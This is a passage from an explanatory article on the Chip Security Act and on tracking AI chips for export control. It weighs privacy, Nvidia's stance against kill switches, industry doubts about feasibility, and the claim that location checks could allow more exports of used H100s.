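A shared list of serial numbers and owners could also compromise privacy by revealing which companies were expanding and which were selling equipment to raise cash. Marketplaces could limit this by answering only yes or no when someone submits a serial number. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that checks based on reply times would not allow government surveillance. This is fairly convincing for a test that shows only which chip responded and roughly how far away it is, but less so for Fleet Intelligence, which also monitors the condition of a customer's GPUs.

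Nvidia has said that it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids these, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. That passage answers the claim that the bill would force Nvidia to add a kill switch, but it does not ban kill switches. Any new firmware could also contain security flaws, but so could the updates Nvidia already releases.

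The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The H100 prototype and Fleet Intelligence both suggest that tracking is feasible for newer chips. The association's objection is stronger for A100s already sold.

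Supporters also argue that location checks could allow more exports, because BIS would not have to choose between blocking sales and risking diversion. This could also be true of used chips. If the Manila company could prove that its first 64 H100s were still there, BIS and the dealer would have less reason to hesitate over its next order. Rudometkin told Martin that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.
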